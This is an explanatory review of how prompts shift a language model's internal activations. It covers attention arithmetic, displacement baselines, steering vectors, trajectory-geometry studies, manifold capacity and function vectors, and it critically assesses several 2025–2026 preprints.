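# Prompt geometry: how prompts move a language model's internal activations, and what that implies for steering

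## What it means for a prompt to move a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A prompt is text that a user or developer gives the model to shape what it produces. It can be an instruction, which describes the task or the behaviour wanted, or a set of demonstrations, which are worked examples. Both kinds of prompt work by changing the model's activations, which are the vectors the model computes as it processes text, one for each piece of text at each stage of processing. Prompts do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

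An engineer can also change the activations without changing the text, by adding a vector to them while the model runs. This is called activation steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) describes a prompt as a change of starting point and steering as a deflection along the way. Since both change the activations, researchers can measure what a prompt does to them and then see how much of that change an added vector reproduces. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) notes that steering methods do worse than plain prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A prompt presumably does something to the activations that the usual vectors don't. Most of the direct measurements date from 2025 and 2026 and come from preprints on open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small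 by current standards.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds to it. If h_l is a token's vector after layer l, then

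h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. They analyzed only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, but the sum comes from the architecture. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the same equation for models of up to 32 billion parameters. From here on, "activation" means this vector for one token at one layer.

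The feed-forward part of a layer works on each token separately. Only the attention part carries information from one token to another, so a prompt has no other route to the text that follows it. Attention runs in several parallel units, or heads. Within a head, learned matrices turn each token's activation into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token in view, turns each comparison into a weight, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the weight of token j and the output o as

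a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d)

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

where q is the query, k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. Queries and keys settle where information comes from; values settle what it is. One more matrix maps the output back to the size of the residual stream, where the layer adds up the contributions of all its heads.

The readout follows the last layer. It rescales the final activation to a standard size, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The readout fits only the last layer. On two 32-billion-parameter models, Lombardo and colleagues found that it recovered almost nothing from activations before the final stretch of layers, while a trained correction picked out the eventual token in about a fifth of cases at the first layer. A change halfway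 through the layers therefore has no direct translation into words, and seeing its effect requires running the remaining layers.

### Two kinds of trajectory

Activations can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A layer trajectory follows one column from the first layer to the last, showing what the model does to a single token. A token trajectory follows one row from token to token. Papers call both simply "trajectories" and often measure their curvature the same way, as the angle between one step and the next, where a step is the difference between neighbouring points. If every angle is zero, the trajectory is a straight line.

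Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compute this angle from layer to layer. Each of their points, however, is generally an average over all the tokens of a prompt, which makes it impossible to tell whether a change touched every token a little or a few tokens a lot. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the angle to steps between successive tokens within one layer, and averages three neighbouring angles to describe the context just before a token. The "straightening" in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) is likewise a property of token sequences. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, report "straighter hidden-state trajectories" at the ends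 of sentences, a phrase that by itself would fit either sense. A row of the grid can be straight while every column bends, so a result about one kind of trajectory does not carry over to the other. (A looser usage also exists: the "generation trajectory" in Zhu and Zhu is the course of the text the model writes.)

### Displacement and its baseline

To isolate a prompt's effect, run the same text through the model with the prompt and without it, and subtract:

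displacement = activation with the prompt − activation without it

for the same token at the same layer. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and goes from (3, 0) to (3, 4). The displacement is (0, 4). The norm, or length, rises from 3 to 5, and the direction turns by 53 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 3/5. The projection onto the second axis, meaning the length of the activation's component along it, goes from 0 to 4, while the projection onto the first axis stays at 3.

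The effect of a displacement also depends on the starting point. Adding the same (0, 4) to an activation at (0, 3) gives (0, 7), which more than doubles the norm but leaves the direction unchanged. A readout that rescales every input to the same length would respond to the first change but not to this one. The size of a displacement alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

The subtraction requires identical tokens in both runs, but a model would write different words with and without the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore have the model write a response with the prompt, then feed that response back to it both with and without the prompt. If the model is prompted to flatter, the run without the prompt also processes the flattering response, so the subtraction leaves out any effect the prompt has through the words it led the model to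 write. It keeps only the effect carried through the activations.

Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish two baselines for "without the prompt." The first is a fully unprompted run, so the difference at a layer includes everything the prompt has done up to that layer. For the second, prompted activations are fed into a layer and the prompt's influence is removed in that layer only, which isolates the layer's own contribution. Displacement here means the accumulated difference, measured against the fully unprompted run.

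Measuring the displacement also requires choosing a baseline, either no prompt or a neutral text of equal length. Any text at the front takes up attention and pushes the later tokens to higher positions, an offset that *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks explicitly in its proofs. With an empty baseline, the displacement therefore mixes the effect of the prompt's content with the effect of having any prompt there.

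### How a prompt reaches later tokens

In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), an early study of trainable prompts, noted that a prefix therefore affects every activation to its right. Tokens before a prompt are unaffected, so their displacement is zero. When the prompt comes first, the activations at its own positions depend only on the prompt, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows by induction over the layers. Each attention head therefore has one fixed set of keys and values from the prompt, which every later token uses.

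Take one head and one later token. Hold fixed its query and everything the head receives from the rest of the text. Let A be the sum of the attention weights on the text and B the sum of the weights on the prompt. Without the prompt, the output is o_x, the weighted average of the text's values. Write o_p for the weighted average of the prompt's values alone. With the prompt in place, both sets of values enter one average, whose denominator grows from A to A + B:

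output = (A o_x + B o_p) / (A + B) = (1 − w) o_x + w o_p

Here w = B / (A + B) is the prompt's share of attention. Subtracting o_x gives the shift:

shift = w (o_p − o_x)

He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this identity for trainable prefixes in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. The identity is exact and does not depend on training, so it also holds for ordinary prompt tokens.

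Let o_x = (1, 0) and o_p = (0, 4). A token with weights of 3 on the text and 1 on the prompt has w = 0.25, so its output shifts by (−0.25, 1). A token with weights of 1 on the text and 3 on the prompt has w = 0.75, so its output shifts by (−0.75, 3). Both shifts have the same direction, but the second is three times as long. The same prompt can shift one token's output much more than another's because their queries match the prompt's keys to different degrees.

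The two shares sum to one, so any increase in the prompt's share reduces the text's share by the same amount. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes a trade-off between prefix and input to this constraint and proposes removing the prefix from the shared average. If o_p equals o_x, the shift is zero for any w, so the prompt does not change that head's output for a token whose context already supplies the same content.

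The direction was the same for both tokens in the example because they had the same o_x and the same o_p. Real tokens usually differ in o_x, since each follows different text. They can also differ in o_p if the prompt has several tokens, because o_p is then an average of the prompt tokens' values, with weights that depend on the query. With a one-token prompt, o_p is that token's value whatever the query. If two prompt tokens have the values (0, 4) and (4, 0), a query that weights them 3 to 1 gives o_p = (1, 3), and one that weights them 1 to 3 gives (3, 1). When o_x = (1, 0) for both queries, the shifts point along (0, 3) and (2, 1), which are 63 degrees apart. As He and colleagues note, o_p is always a mixture of the same few prompt values, so within one head a five-token prompt gives o_p at most five independent directions.

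All of this assumes that the head's other inputs stay fixed. In the first layer they do, apart from changes in position, because the text tokens' activations are still just their embeddings. From the second layer on, the prompt has already changed the text's activations, and therefore the text's own queries, keys and values. The prompt then acts both through its own keys and values and through the text tokens it has changed. The nonlinear feed-forward layers alter the result further. A displacement in a late layer combines all of these effects, so no formula this short can describe it.

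The arithmetic does show what a neutral baseline buys. Let a neutral prompt have the average value o_n and, for simplicity, the same share w. Subtracting its output from that of the real prompt leaves

w (o_p − o_n)

The text's term cancels. With o_n = (0, 1) and w = 0.25, the difference is (0, 0.75), compared with (−0.25, 1) for the empty baseline. The −0.25 came only from diluting the text's own contribution, which any prompt with the same share would have done. Equal length makes equal shares more plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because the share depends on the keys as well as the number of tokens. Both baselines are legitimate, but they measure different effects, so the sizes of displacements are not comparable between studies that used different baselines.

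### Difference in means and constant steering

Ostermann and colleagues break steering into three steps: pick a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector to the activations at chosen layers during generation. A common recipe for the second step is the difference in means. Collect activations h at one layer for a set P of texts that show the behaviour and a set N of texts that do not, and subtract the averages:

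v = mean of h over P − mean of h over N

Constant steering then adds v at a single strength α to every token i that it steers:

h_i → h_i + α v

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of steering strength, α, as still largely heuristic. If α is too high, the output degenerates, for instance because the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

If P and N are the same texts with and without a prompt, and the averages run over the same tokens, v is exactly the average displacement. Constant steering at α = 1 then shifts every token by that average instead of by its own displacement. For the two tokens with shifts of (−0.25, 1) and (−0.75, 3), the average is (−0.5, 2), which is twice the first token's shift and two thirds of the second's. Raising α to 1.5 matches the second token's shift but gives the first token three times its own. No single α reproduces both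 shifts, but a strength that varies by token does (0.5 for the first, 1.5 for the second). Where the shifts differ in direction, as they did with the two-token prompt, one vector cannot reproduce them all at any strength.

Heyman and Vandeputte state that prompting would reduce to constant steering at a given layer if all displacements lay along one direction and had the same length. The second assumption fails in their measurements, where the strength varies widely from token to token. However, matching every displacement may not be necessary. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions and with the context fixed, changing a single existing token can give an attention head the same output as adding a prompt.

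Constant steering adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, so it shifts them all equally. The steps between neighbouring tokens do not change, so the token trajectory at that layer keeps its curvature. The distances among the activations of different inputs, a pattern researchers call representational geometry, also stay the same. If a prompt bends the token trajectory or draws some inputs closer together, constant steering cannot reproduce this at the layer where it acts, although later layers may respond to the shift in ways that alter both the curvature and the distances. A constant vector can be set to match the average displacement a prompt causes. It is not yet known which other features of the prompt's effect a steering vector can copy, and which of them the model's behaviour depends on.

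## Measurements of activation trajectories under different prompts

One way to look for such features is to record a model's activations under different prompts, without intervening, and describe the shapes they form. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 started this way, and they report that reasoning questions, emotional wording and assigned identities each correspond to a characteristic geometry. All four are preprints, and no independent group appears to have replicated any of them.

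Most of their measurements compare the activations of different texts, so they are not displacements. Any difference between the texts, such as length or vocabulary, can show up as a difference in shape.

### Length, turning angle, convergence and effective dimension

The length of a layer trajectory is the sum of the lengths of its steps. Suppose an activation with two coordinates starts at (1, 0), moves to (3, 0) after one layer and to (3, 2) after the next. Each step has length 2, so the trajectory has length 4. The net displacement, the straight-line distance from start to finish, is about 2.83. The steps (2, 0) and (0, 2) are perpendicular, so the turning angle between them is 90 degrees. Doubling every vector doubles the trajectory's length to 8 and leaves the angle unchanged.

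The angle stays the same under rescaling only if every layer is scaled by the same factor. If the last activation alone doubles, from (3, 2) to (6, 4), the second step becomes (3, 4) and the angle falls to 53 degrees, although no activation has changed direction. Norms usually grow with depth as each layer adds its output, so uneven growth can change the angles as well as the length.

For a group of related prompts, Pandey and colleagues define a convergence index at each layer:

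convergence index = mean distance to prompts outside the group − mean distance within the group

If ten prompts about animals lie an average of 0.6 from each other and 1.0 from all the other prompts, the index is 0.4. The reported values use activations scaled to length 1, so growing norms cannot inflate them.

Effective dimension describes a cloud of activations, one per prompt, at a single layer. Let λ_i be the variance of the cloud along its i-th principal axis, where the first axis is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. A common definition is the participation ratio:

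effective dimension = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one axis. The ratio depends on which prompts are included, and it does not describe the activation path of any single prompt.

### Reasoning questions and charged words

Pandey and colleagues ran 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts form five families of thirty: semantic categories, small lexical variations (such as "cat" and "a cat"), analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words. The mean turning angle was 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning, 31 to 35 for analogies and 15 to 18 for lexical variations. Reasoning prompts also had the longest trajectories. The differences in angle between families shrank to under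 3 degrees in models with random weights, so they depend on training.

A trained model can still respond to prompt length, and the paper doesn't report matching lengths between families. Length matters because most of the paper's points are averages over a prompt's tokens. Suppose the first token's activation moves by (4, 0) twice, while every other token's activation moves by (1, 0) and then (0, 1). The averaged path turns by 14 degrees for a two-token prompt and 45 degrees for a five-token prompt, although the individual tokens follow the same paths in both. The larger angle for reasoning could therefore be partly an effect of longer prompts. Repeating the comparison token by token, with prompts of equal length, would test this.

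*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) used prompts that were much more similar to each other. Each of its 20 prompt sets has one sentence frame, with a neutral version and four versions that carry an emotional, moral or other charge. The four charges are moderately negative, strongly negative, moderately positive and strongly positive. In one set, the neutral version tells the reader to practise a presentation "repeatedly", and the charged versions replace that word with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately". The models were Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b.

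Charged wording hardly changed the average curvature across all sets. In LLaMA the mean was 0.0743 for neutral sentences and between 0.0745 and 0.0750 for charged ones, a rise of less than 1 percent. In Gemma only one of the four charged versions exceeded the neutral mean. The average absolute change was larger, roughly a tenth of the mean curvature in LLaMA, so local increases and decreases must have largely cancelled. Strong wording produced significantly larger changes than moderate wording only for positive words in LLaMA (p = 0.006 for curvature and 0.016 for step length). Manson ran eight such comparisons, so a strict correction requires p below 0.00625, which the curvature result only just meets.

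Manson's curvature is also a different quantity from the turning angle. It is the textbook curvature of a path, which is roughly the amount of turning per unit of distance:

κ = √(|v|² |a|² − (v · a)²) / |v|³

where v is the average step around a layer and a is the change from one step to the next. With ordinary distances, the path from (1, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 2) has κ = 1.41. Doubling every vector halves κ to 0.71, while the turning angle stays at 90 degrees.

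This dependence on scale complicates two of Manson's findings. Across prompts, curvature and step length had a correlation of −0.89 in LLaMA and −0.56 in Gemma, which Manson reads as a possible trade-off in the model between moving far and turning sharply. But the formula gives prompts with longer steps a lower curvature even if they turn by the same angle, so some negative correlation would arise without any such trade-off. Manson also concludes that Gemma bends less than LLaMA. Gemma's curvature values are about 2,000 times smaller, but its changes in step length are 400 to 600 times larger, so much of the curvature gap may be a difference in units.

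Manson measures the distance of each step by how much the step would change the readout's scores for the vocabulary. Since the readout fits only the last layer, it is unclear what these distances mean in the middle of the network.

Manson observed that the curvature first differs at the charged word. The architecture rules out an earlier difference, since tokens cannot attend to later ones. At the charged word, the subtraction compares the activations of two different words, so any substitution would produce some difference. Manson acknowledges that the study has no synonym swaps, which would show how much of the change comes from emotional or moral charge rather than from the change of word.

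Results from other models suggest that this control matters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a preprint on emotion in language models, uses a silhouette score to measure how tightly activations cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points sit closer to their own group than to others. In the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score was 0.117 when texts were grouped by the stimulus set they came from and 0.044 when they were grouped by emotion, so surface features of the texts shaped the geometry more than emotion did. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the order reversed, with scores of 0.066 for stimulus set and 0.091 for emotion. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, however, instruction tuning weakened the emotion clusters, so its effect on them is not consistent across model families.

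### Shared meaning and shared words

Pandey and colleagues measured convergence indices for three semantic categories (animals, vehicles and emotions), with ten prompts each. The indices were near zero in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers, at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With randomly shuffled category labels, the peaks were 0.02 to 0.03.

Shuffling the labels shows that the categories are real groups, but not what holds them together, because prompts that merely shared a phrase would pass the same test. The low values in the early layers are better evidence on that question, because shared words would already bring prompts together at the embeddings, before any layer has acted. Repeated vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain a convergence that starts halfway through the network. The authors also found that the rise disappeared when they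 shuffled the order of the layers, but this adds little, because the index at each layer does not depend on the order and the shuffle only rearranges the points on the plot.

Ambiguous words let researchers vary the context while holding the word constant. Pandey and colleagues placed 15 such words in two contexts each, as in "river bank" and "savings bank". They report that the distance between the word's activations in the two contexts grew about fivefold from the first layer to the last, compared with 1.1-fold for unambiguous controls, and that the separation began at 21 to 23 percent of the network's depth. If correct, this would be a clear case of context pushing activations further apart as they pass through the layers. But the finding needs confirmation before anyone builds on it, because the caption of the figure that plots the effect gives a ratio of 6.5 from "mock data", and the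 distances in the text for GPT-2 (0.11 and 0.67) imply a ratio of 6.1, not the stated 5.6.

Varying meaning and vocabulary independently is a better way to separate their effects. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, expresses the same logical propositions through different subject matter. If trajectories with the same logic resemble each other across subjects, shared topic words cannot be the reason. Pandey and colleagues' reasoning family does not pair the same logic with different subjects.

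Paraphrases are a weaker version of the same idea. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) compared a document describing an AI agent's identity and seven paraphrases of it with seven structurally matched controls, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The two groups differed by more than 1.88 standard deviations at all three layers measured. Paraphrases rule out an effect of exact wording, though they can still share names and topics with the original. The reported p-value, below 10⁻²⁷, also looks far too small. With seven documents per group, a difference of 1.88 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.004. The reported value presumably comes from treating every pair of documents as an independent observation.

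### Identity prompts of equal length

Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas (2026), in *From Direction to Magnitude*, controlled for prompt length. They compared a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) that specifies an identity with both a generic assistant prompt of the same length and a 26-token baseline. They tested four models, which were Gemma-4-E4B before and after instruction tuning, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

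Their trajectories run along the generated text, and their main measure is another kind of curvature. They link each activation to its nearest neighbours to form a graph and compute the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of every link. The curvature is positive if the neighbourhoods of the two linked points are closer together than the points themselves, and negative if they are farther apart. They then measure how much the distribution of these values differs from one prompt to another.

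In the untuned Gemma, the identity prompt was distinguishable when they chose neighbours by angle, which ignores the activations' norms (p = 0.002). In the tuned Gemma, it was not distinguishable by angle (p = 0.439) but still was by ordinary distance, which also depends on norms (p = 0.042). They conclude that tuning moved the identity prompt's effect from the direction of the activations to their norm. The norm of the first generated activation was also lowest under the identity prompt. Prompt length cannot explain this, since the generic prompt was equally long.

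The conclusion is still fragile. A p-value of 0.439 means the test found no significant difference in direction, which is not evidence that there is none. A p-value of 0.042 would not remain significant after correction for even two comparisons, and the study uses five metrics on four models. Castillo and colleagues also say the shift is specific to Gemma's multimodal tuning and absent under the other two training methods, but Gemma is the only model they measured both before and after tuning. The manuscript is labeled a working draft.

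As a control, and like Heyman and Vandeputte, Castillo and colleagues also fed the model the same text under each prompt to isolate displacement. They attribute about 30 percent of the difference in cosine similarity found in free writing to the prompt itself. The rest presumably comes from differences in the text the model wrote. If that proportion is typical, studies that compare freely generated answers mostly measure the effect of those differences in text.

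### A few directions that separate prompts

The largest of the four studies by far covers 18 open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, records the activation of each prompt's last token at every layer, which fixes the choice of token and avoids averaging. There are three prompt sets:

- 224 constrained prompts, made from 14 questions with one-token answers, each in 16 versions that vary the phrasing, the format and the amount of clutter;
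- 96 story openings in 12 categories;
- 84 diverse prompts in 21 groups, including code, mathematics and several languages.

Guda starts with the prediction direction, the readout matrix's row for the token the model is about to predict. Guda removes each activation's component along this direction, then finds the directions in which the remainders vary most across prompts (the leading directions) and the next most variable ones (the secondary directions). On the constrained prompts, the leading directions had an effective dimension of about 4 and the secondary directions about 10.5, averaged over ten instruction-tuned models. With the prediction direction, these total fewer than 20 dimensions in a residual stream of 2,880 to 8,192. Neither effective dimension grew with model width.

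The number is small in large part because the prompts were built from only 14 questions, which gives the activations few ways to differ. On the story openings, the leading directions alone had an average effective dimension of 13.6. In a follow-up post, Guda reports that clutter, paraphrase and format barely changed the spectrum of variances, while including more distinct questions widened it even when the number of prompts stayed the same.

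Guda uses "close to the prediction" to describe this small subspace's place in the order of extraction. The leading and secondary directions are perpendicular to the prediction direction by construction. Guda also emphasizes that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so the large angle does not by itself show that models represent the two separately. Removing a direction nearly perpendicular to the main axes can also hardly change those axes. Removing some other direction might well leave the same leading directions, but Guda states that the study did not try this.

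Unlike the other three studies, Guda also intervened on the activations. While ten models continued 80 of the story openings, Guda rotated the activation within a chosen set of directions at about 70 percent of the network's depth, at every generated token. This scrambles the activation's coordinates in those directions but preserves its norm. Rotating the leading directions changed the first token for 64 percent of prompts, and in 42 percent of cases it changed the kind of response, for example from continuing the story to commenting on the sentence. Rotating the secondary directions changed the first token for 28 percent and the kind of response for 9 percent. Rotating random directions changed the kind of response in 1.5 percent of cases, and the output first differed at the 23rd token on average. Most outputs remained coherent.

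This is good evidence that the directions in which prompts differ most affect how a model frames its answer. Part of the gap may come from the size of the intervention, because a rotation moves an activation further when the rotated directions hold more of its norm, and random directions usually hold little. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because Guda also rotated a larger set of directions, which held 23 to 31 percent of the squared norm outside the prediction, leading and secondary directions, and the output changed as late as it did for the secondary directions.

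A second experiment compared direction with magnitude. Guda took the part of the activation outside the small subspace and either scrambled its direction or halved its length. On the diverse prompts, scrambling left 6 percent of outputs unchanged and halving left 39 percent. But scrambling makes a vector roughly perpendicular to its old direction, which moves it by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times its length, so scrambling is nearly three times as large a change. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes that move the vector the same distance. According to Guda's summary, it found that changing direction damages next-token prediction substantially more. The paper also reports that magnitude has a distinct role of its own. Trajectory length rises whenever norms do, so it probably includes many changes that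 have little effect on the output.

### The shape of a path and what the model does

Even a reliable difference in trajectory shape between two kinds of prompt would not show that the shape affects the model's behaviour. A reasoning question changes both the shape and the answer, so the two can be correlated without either causing the other. Pandey and colleagues describe all their findings as observational, and Manson collected no outputs to compare with the geometry.

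The readout uses only the last activation of a path. A path from (1, 0) through (3, 0) to (3, 2) has length 4 and turns 90 degrees, while a straight path from (1, 0) through (2, 1) to (3, 2) has length 2.83. Both end at the same point, so they give the same probabilities for the next token. The intermediate points can still matter because later tokens attend to them, but their effect depends on their positions, and measures of length or angle discard most of that information.

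An early change in the activation path can have little effect on the output. When Guda rotated the leading directions only once, at an early layer, the component in those directions turned by more than 90 degrees. In the seven models without expert routing (a design that sends each token through only part of the network), later layers brought it back to within two degrees of its original direction. The next-token probabilities barely changed. This is a limited test because the rotation affected only a handful of directions.

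Pandey and colleagues suggest that steering might work best near the depth where the two senses of an ambiguous word begin to separate, but no one has tested this in their models. A direct test of whether the path's shape matters would bend the path while holding its last activation fixed, then check whether the text that follows changes. None of the four studies did this. Guda's rotations come closest, but they move the activation, so they show that certain directions matter but not whether the path's length or curvature does.

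## Controlled comparisons of instructions, demonstrations and other contexts

A prompt can tell a model to name a country's capital, or list a few pairs such as Japan and Tokyo and leave the model to infer the task. Both prompts can produce "Cairo" for Egypt. If they do so through the same internal change, a steering vector extracted from one should reproduce the effect of the other. If not, the vector depends on which kind of prompt the researcher used.

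In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B classify the same sentences under different prompts. Both are base models, meaning they had not been instruction-tuned.

### Manifold capacity and readout alignment

The dataset is 1,000 sentences written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each sentence has a sentiment (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), a topic and an intent, with five categories of each. Half the sentences served as demonstrations and half as test items. The instruction prompt describes the task and lists the five categories. The demonstration prompt gives between 1 and 40 sentences with their categories. The baseline is the test sentence preceded only by the label "Text:".

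At every layer, Kirsanov and colleagues recorded the average activation of the test sentence's own tokens and the activation of the last token, which the model uses to predict the category. The activations of all sentences in one category form a cloud, or manifold. Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the space, can tell the clouds apart.

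To compute it, compress the activations at random into D dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates one category from all the others. With many dimensions this nearly always works, and with very few it nearly always fails. If D* is the number of dimensions at which success changes from rare to common, and P is the number of categories, then

capacity = P / D*

Five categories that need 50 dimensions have a capacity of 0.1. If 25 dimensions are enough, the capacity is 0.2.

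Two other measures describe the clouds. Dimension is the participation ratio introduced earlier, computed within each category and averaged. Radius is the largest distance between any two activations in a category, so a single unusual sentence can determine it. Small, low-dimensional clouds are usually easier to separate, but capacity also depends on how the clouds lie relative to one another.

Capacity describes what an ideal decoder could do, but the model has to use its own readout. Readout alignment is how well that readout fits the ideal decoder's boundaries. Suppose joyful sentences have the activation (1, 5) and angry ones (−1, 5), so the first coordinate separates them perfectly. If the readout uses the first coordinate as the score for "Joy" and the second as the score for "Anger", "Anger" always wins with a score of 5, and the model gets every joyful sentence wrong. Adding the vector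 (0, −5) to every activation would make every answer correct without changing the distance between any two activations.

### Where demonstrations and instructions act

At the sentence's own tokens, demonstrations raised capacity in the early and middle layers, peaking around layer 12 of Llama's 32. Instructions had little effect there. The demonstrations also reduced the dimension of the clouds, which constant steering cannot do at the layer where it acts.

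The geometry at these tokens was nearly the same whether Kirsanov and colleagues used correct category labels, arbitrary letters or systematically swapped labels (every "Joy" became "Anger", for example). They conclude that the example sentences reorganize the activations more than the mapping from sentences to labels does.

Prompt length is a possible confound, because forty demonstrations are much longer than one instruction and the baseline has no prompt. A control with unrelated text of the same length as the demonstrations would show how much of the change comes from the examples. An instruction could also shift all of the sentence's activations by the same vector, as constant steering does, and hardly affect capacity, so a flat capacity curve doesn't show that the activations stayed where they were.

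Instructions raised capacity at the last token from about layer 8 through the final layer, and demonstrations raised it further, even when there were only a couple of them. But the instruction gave higher accuracy than prompts with five or fewer demonstrations, and only longer lists did better. With a few demonstrations, then, the model's activations were easier to classify than with the instruction, but the model used them less effectively.

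Some of that gap may come from the answer format. The instruction names all five categories, while a prompt with fewer than five demonstrations must leave at least one out. The scoring also required the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary to be the first token of the correct label, so a model that answered "Happiness" instead of "Joy" was marked wrong.

The clearest evidence about the readout comes from varying which five examples appear in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but the five worst runs had nearly the same last-token capacity at every layer as the five best. Even the worst had higher final-layer capacity than the instruction. Always giving the same label would score 0.2 on this balanced test set, so a score below 0.1 suggests that the model often answered with something other than the five labels.

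Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to poor readout alignment. This is the most natural explanation, but they reached it by elimination. They did not measure alignment directly, for instance by training a separate classifier on the same activations and comparing it with the readout, but they propose doing so in future work. If the misalignment resembles the joy and anger example, adding a constant vector might compensate for badly chosen demonstrations, though they did not test this.

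With swapped labels, last-token capacity was about as high as with correct labels, but accuracy was low whether they scored the answers against the new labels or the original ones. They again conclude that the activations are intact and the readout is at fault. This result is harder to interpret, because capacity doesn't depend on which label goes with which cloud of activations. High capacity shows that the model still groups sentences by sentiment, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the new labels. With arbitrary letters as labels, last-token capacity was itself much lower, and the model needed more examples to infer what the letters meant.

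### Effects on unrelated tasks, and soft prompts

Because each sentence has three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt for one task and measure capacity for another. At the sentence's own tokens, demonstrations of an unrelated task also raised capacity, but less than demonstrations of the same task did, so the labels have some influence at these tokens. This fits the earlier result because letters and swapped names still group the sentences by sentiment, while topic labels group them differently.

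At the last token, unrelated demonstrations raised capacity in the earlier layers and lowered it in the later ones, with more examples lowering it further. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that the model loses unneeded distinctions as it computes its answer.

They also trained soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the input in place of word embeddings. Training adjusts these vectors to make the correct label more probable, without changing the model's weights. Soft prompts were consistently more accurate than demonstrations, even though their last-token activations ended up less separable, with a capacity below that of demonstrations and above that of instructions. They did not produce the peak around layer 12, and their effects came in later layers. Capacity for unrelated tasks fell sharply.

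A soft prompt's length, from 1 to 20 vectors, had no significant relation to its accuracy. This classification task apparently does not need the wider range of directions that a longer prompt gives each attention head.

All these tasks are classifications with short, fixed answers. Kirsanov and colleagues repeated the main single-task experiments on two public datasets, which guards against quirks of machine-written sentences. The use of base models is a bigger limitation for the comparison with instructions, because neither model had been trained to follow them.

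### Task vectors and function vectors

Capacity describes activations but doesn't show what they do. A more direct method is to extract a vector from a prompted run, insert it into a run without the prompt, and see whether the model performs the task. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues ran a model on a series of demonstrations and extracted a task vector, the activation of the last token before the answer at a middle layer. They then used it to overwrite the activation at the same place in a run without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues, also in 2023, built a function vector from the outputs of selected attention heads and added it to the activation instead of overwriting it.

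Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, explain how to choose the heads. First, average each head's output at the final token over prompts that the model answers correctly. Next, give the model demonstrations with shuffled answers, which contain little information about the task. Then replace one head's output with its average from the first step and see how much the correct answer gains:

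score = probability of the correct answer with the replacement − probability without it

A rise from 0.05 to 0.20 gives a score of 0.15. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads.

Davidson and colleagues extended this method to instructions, using 50 simple tasks such as naming capitals. To control for the effect of having any text there, they replaced the shuffled demonstrations with three kinds of uninformative text: tokens sampled from the model, natural passages and instructions for other tasks. These roughly matched the real instructions in length and in the probability the model assigned them. With no prompt, adding an instruction's function vector raised the best models' accuracy from under 20 percent to over 50 percent.

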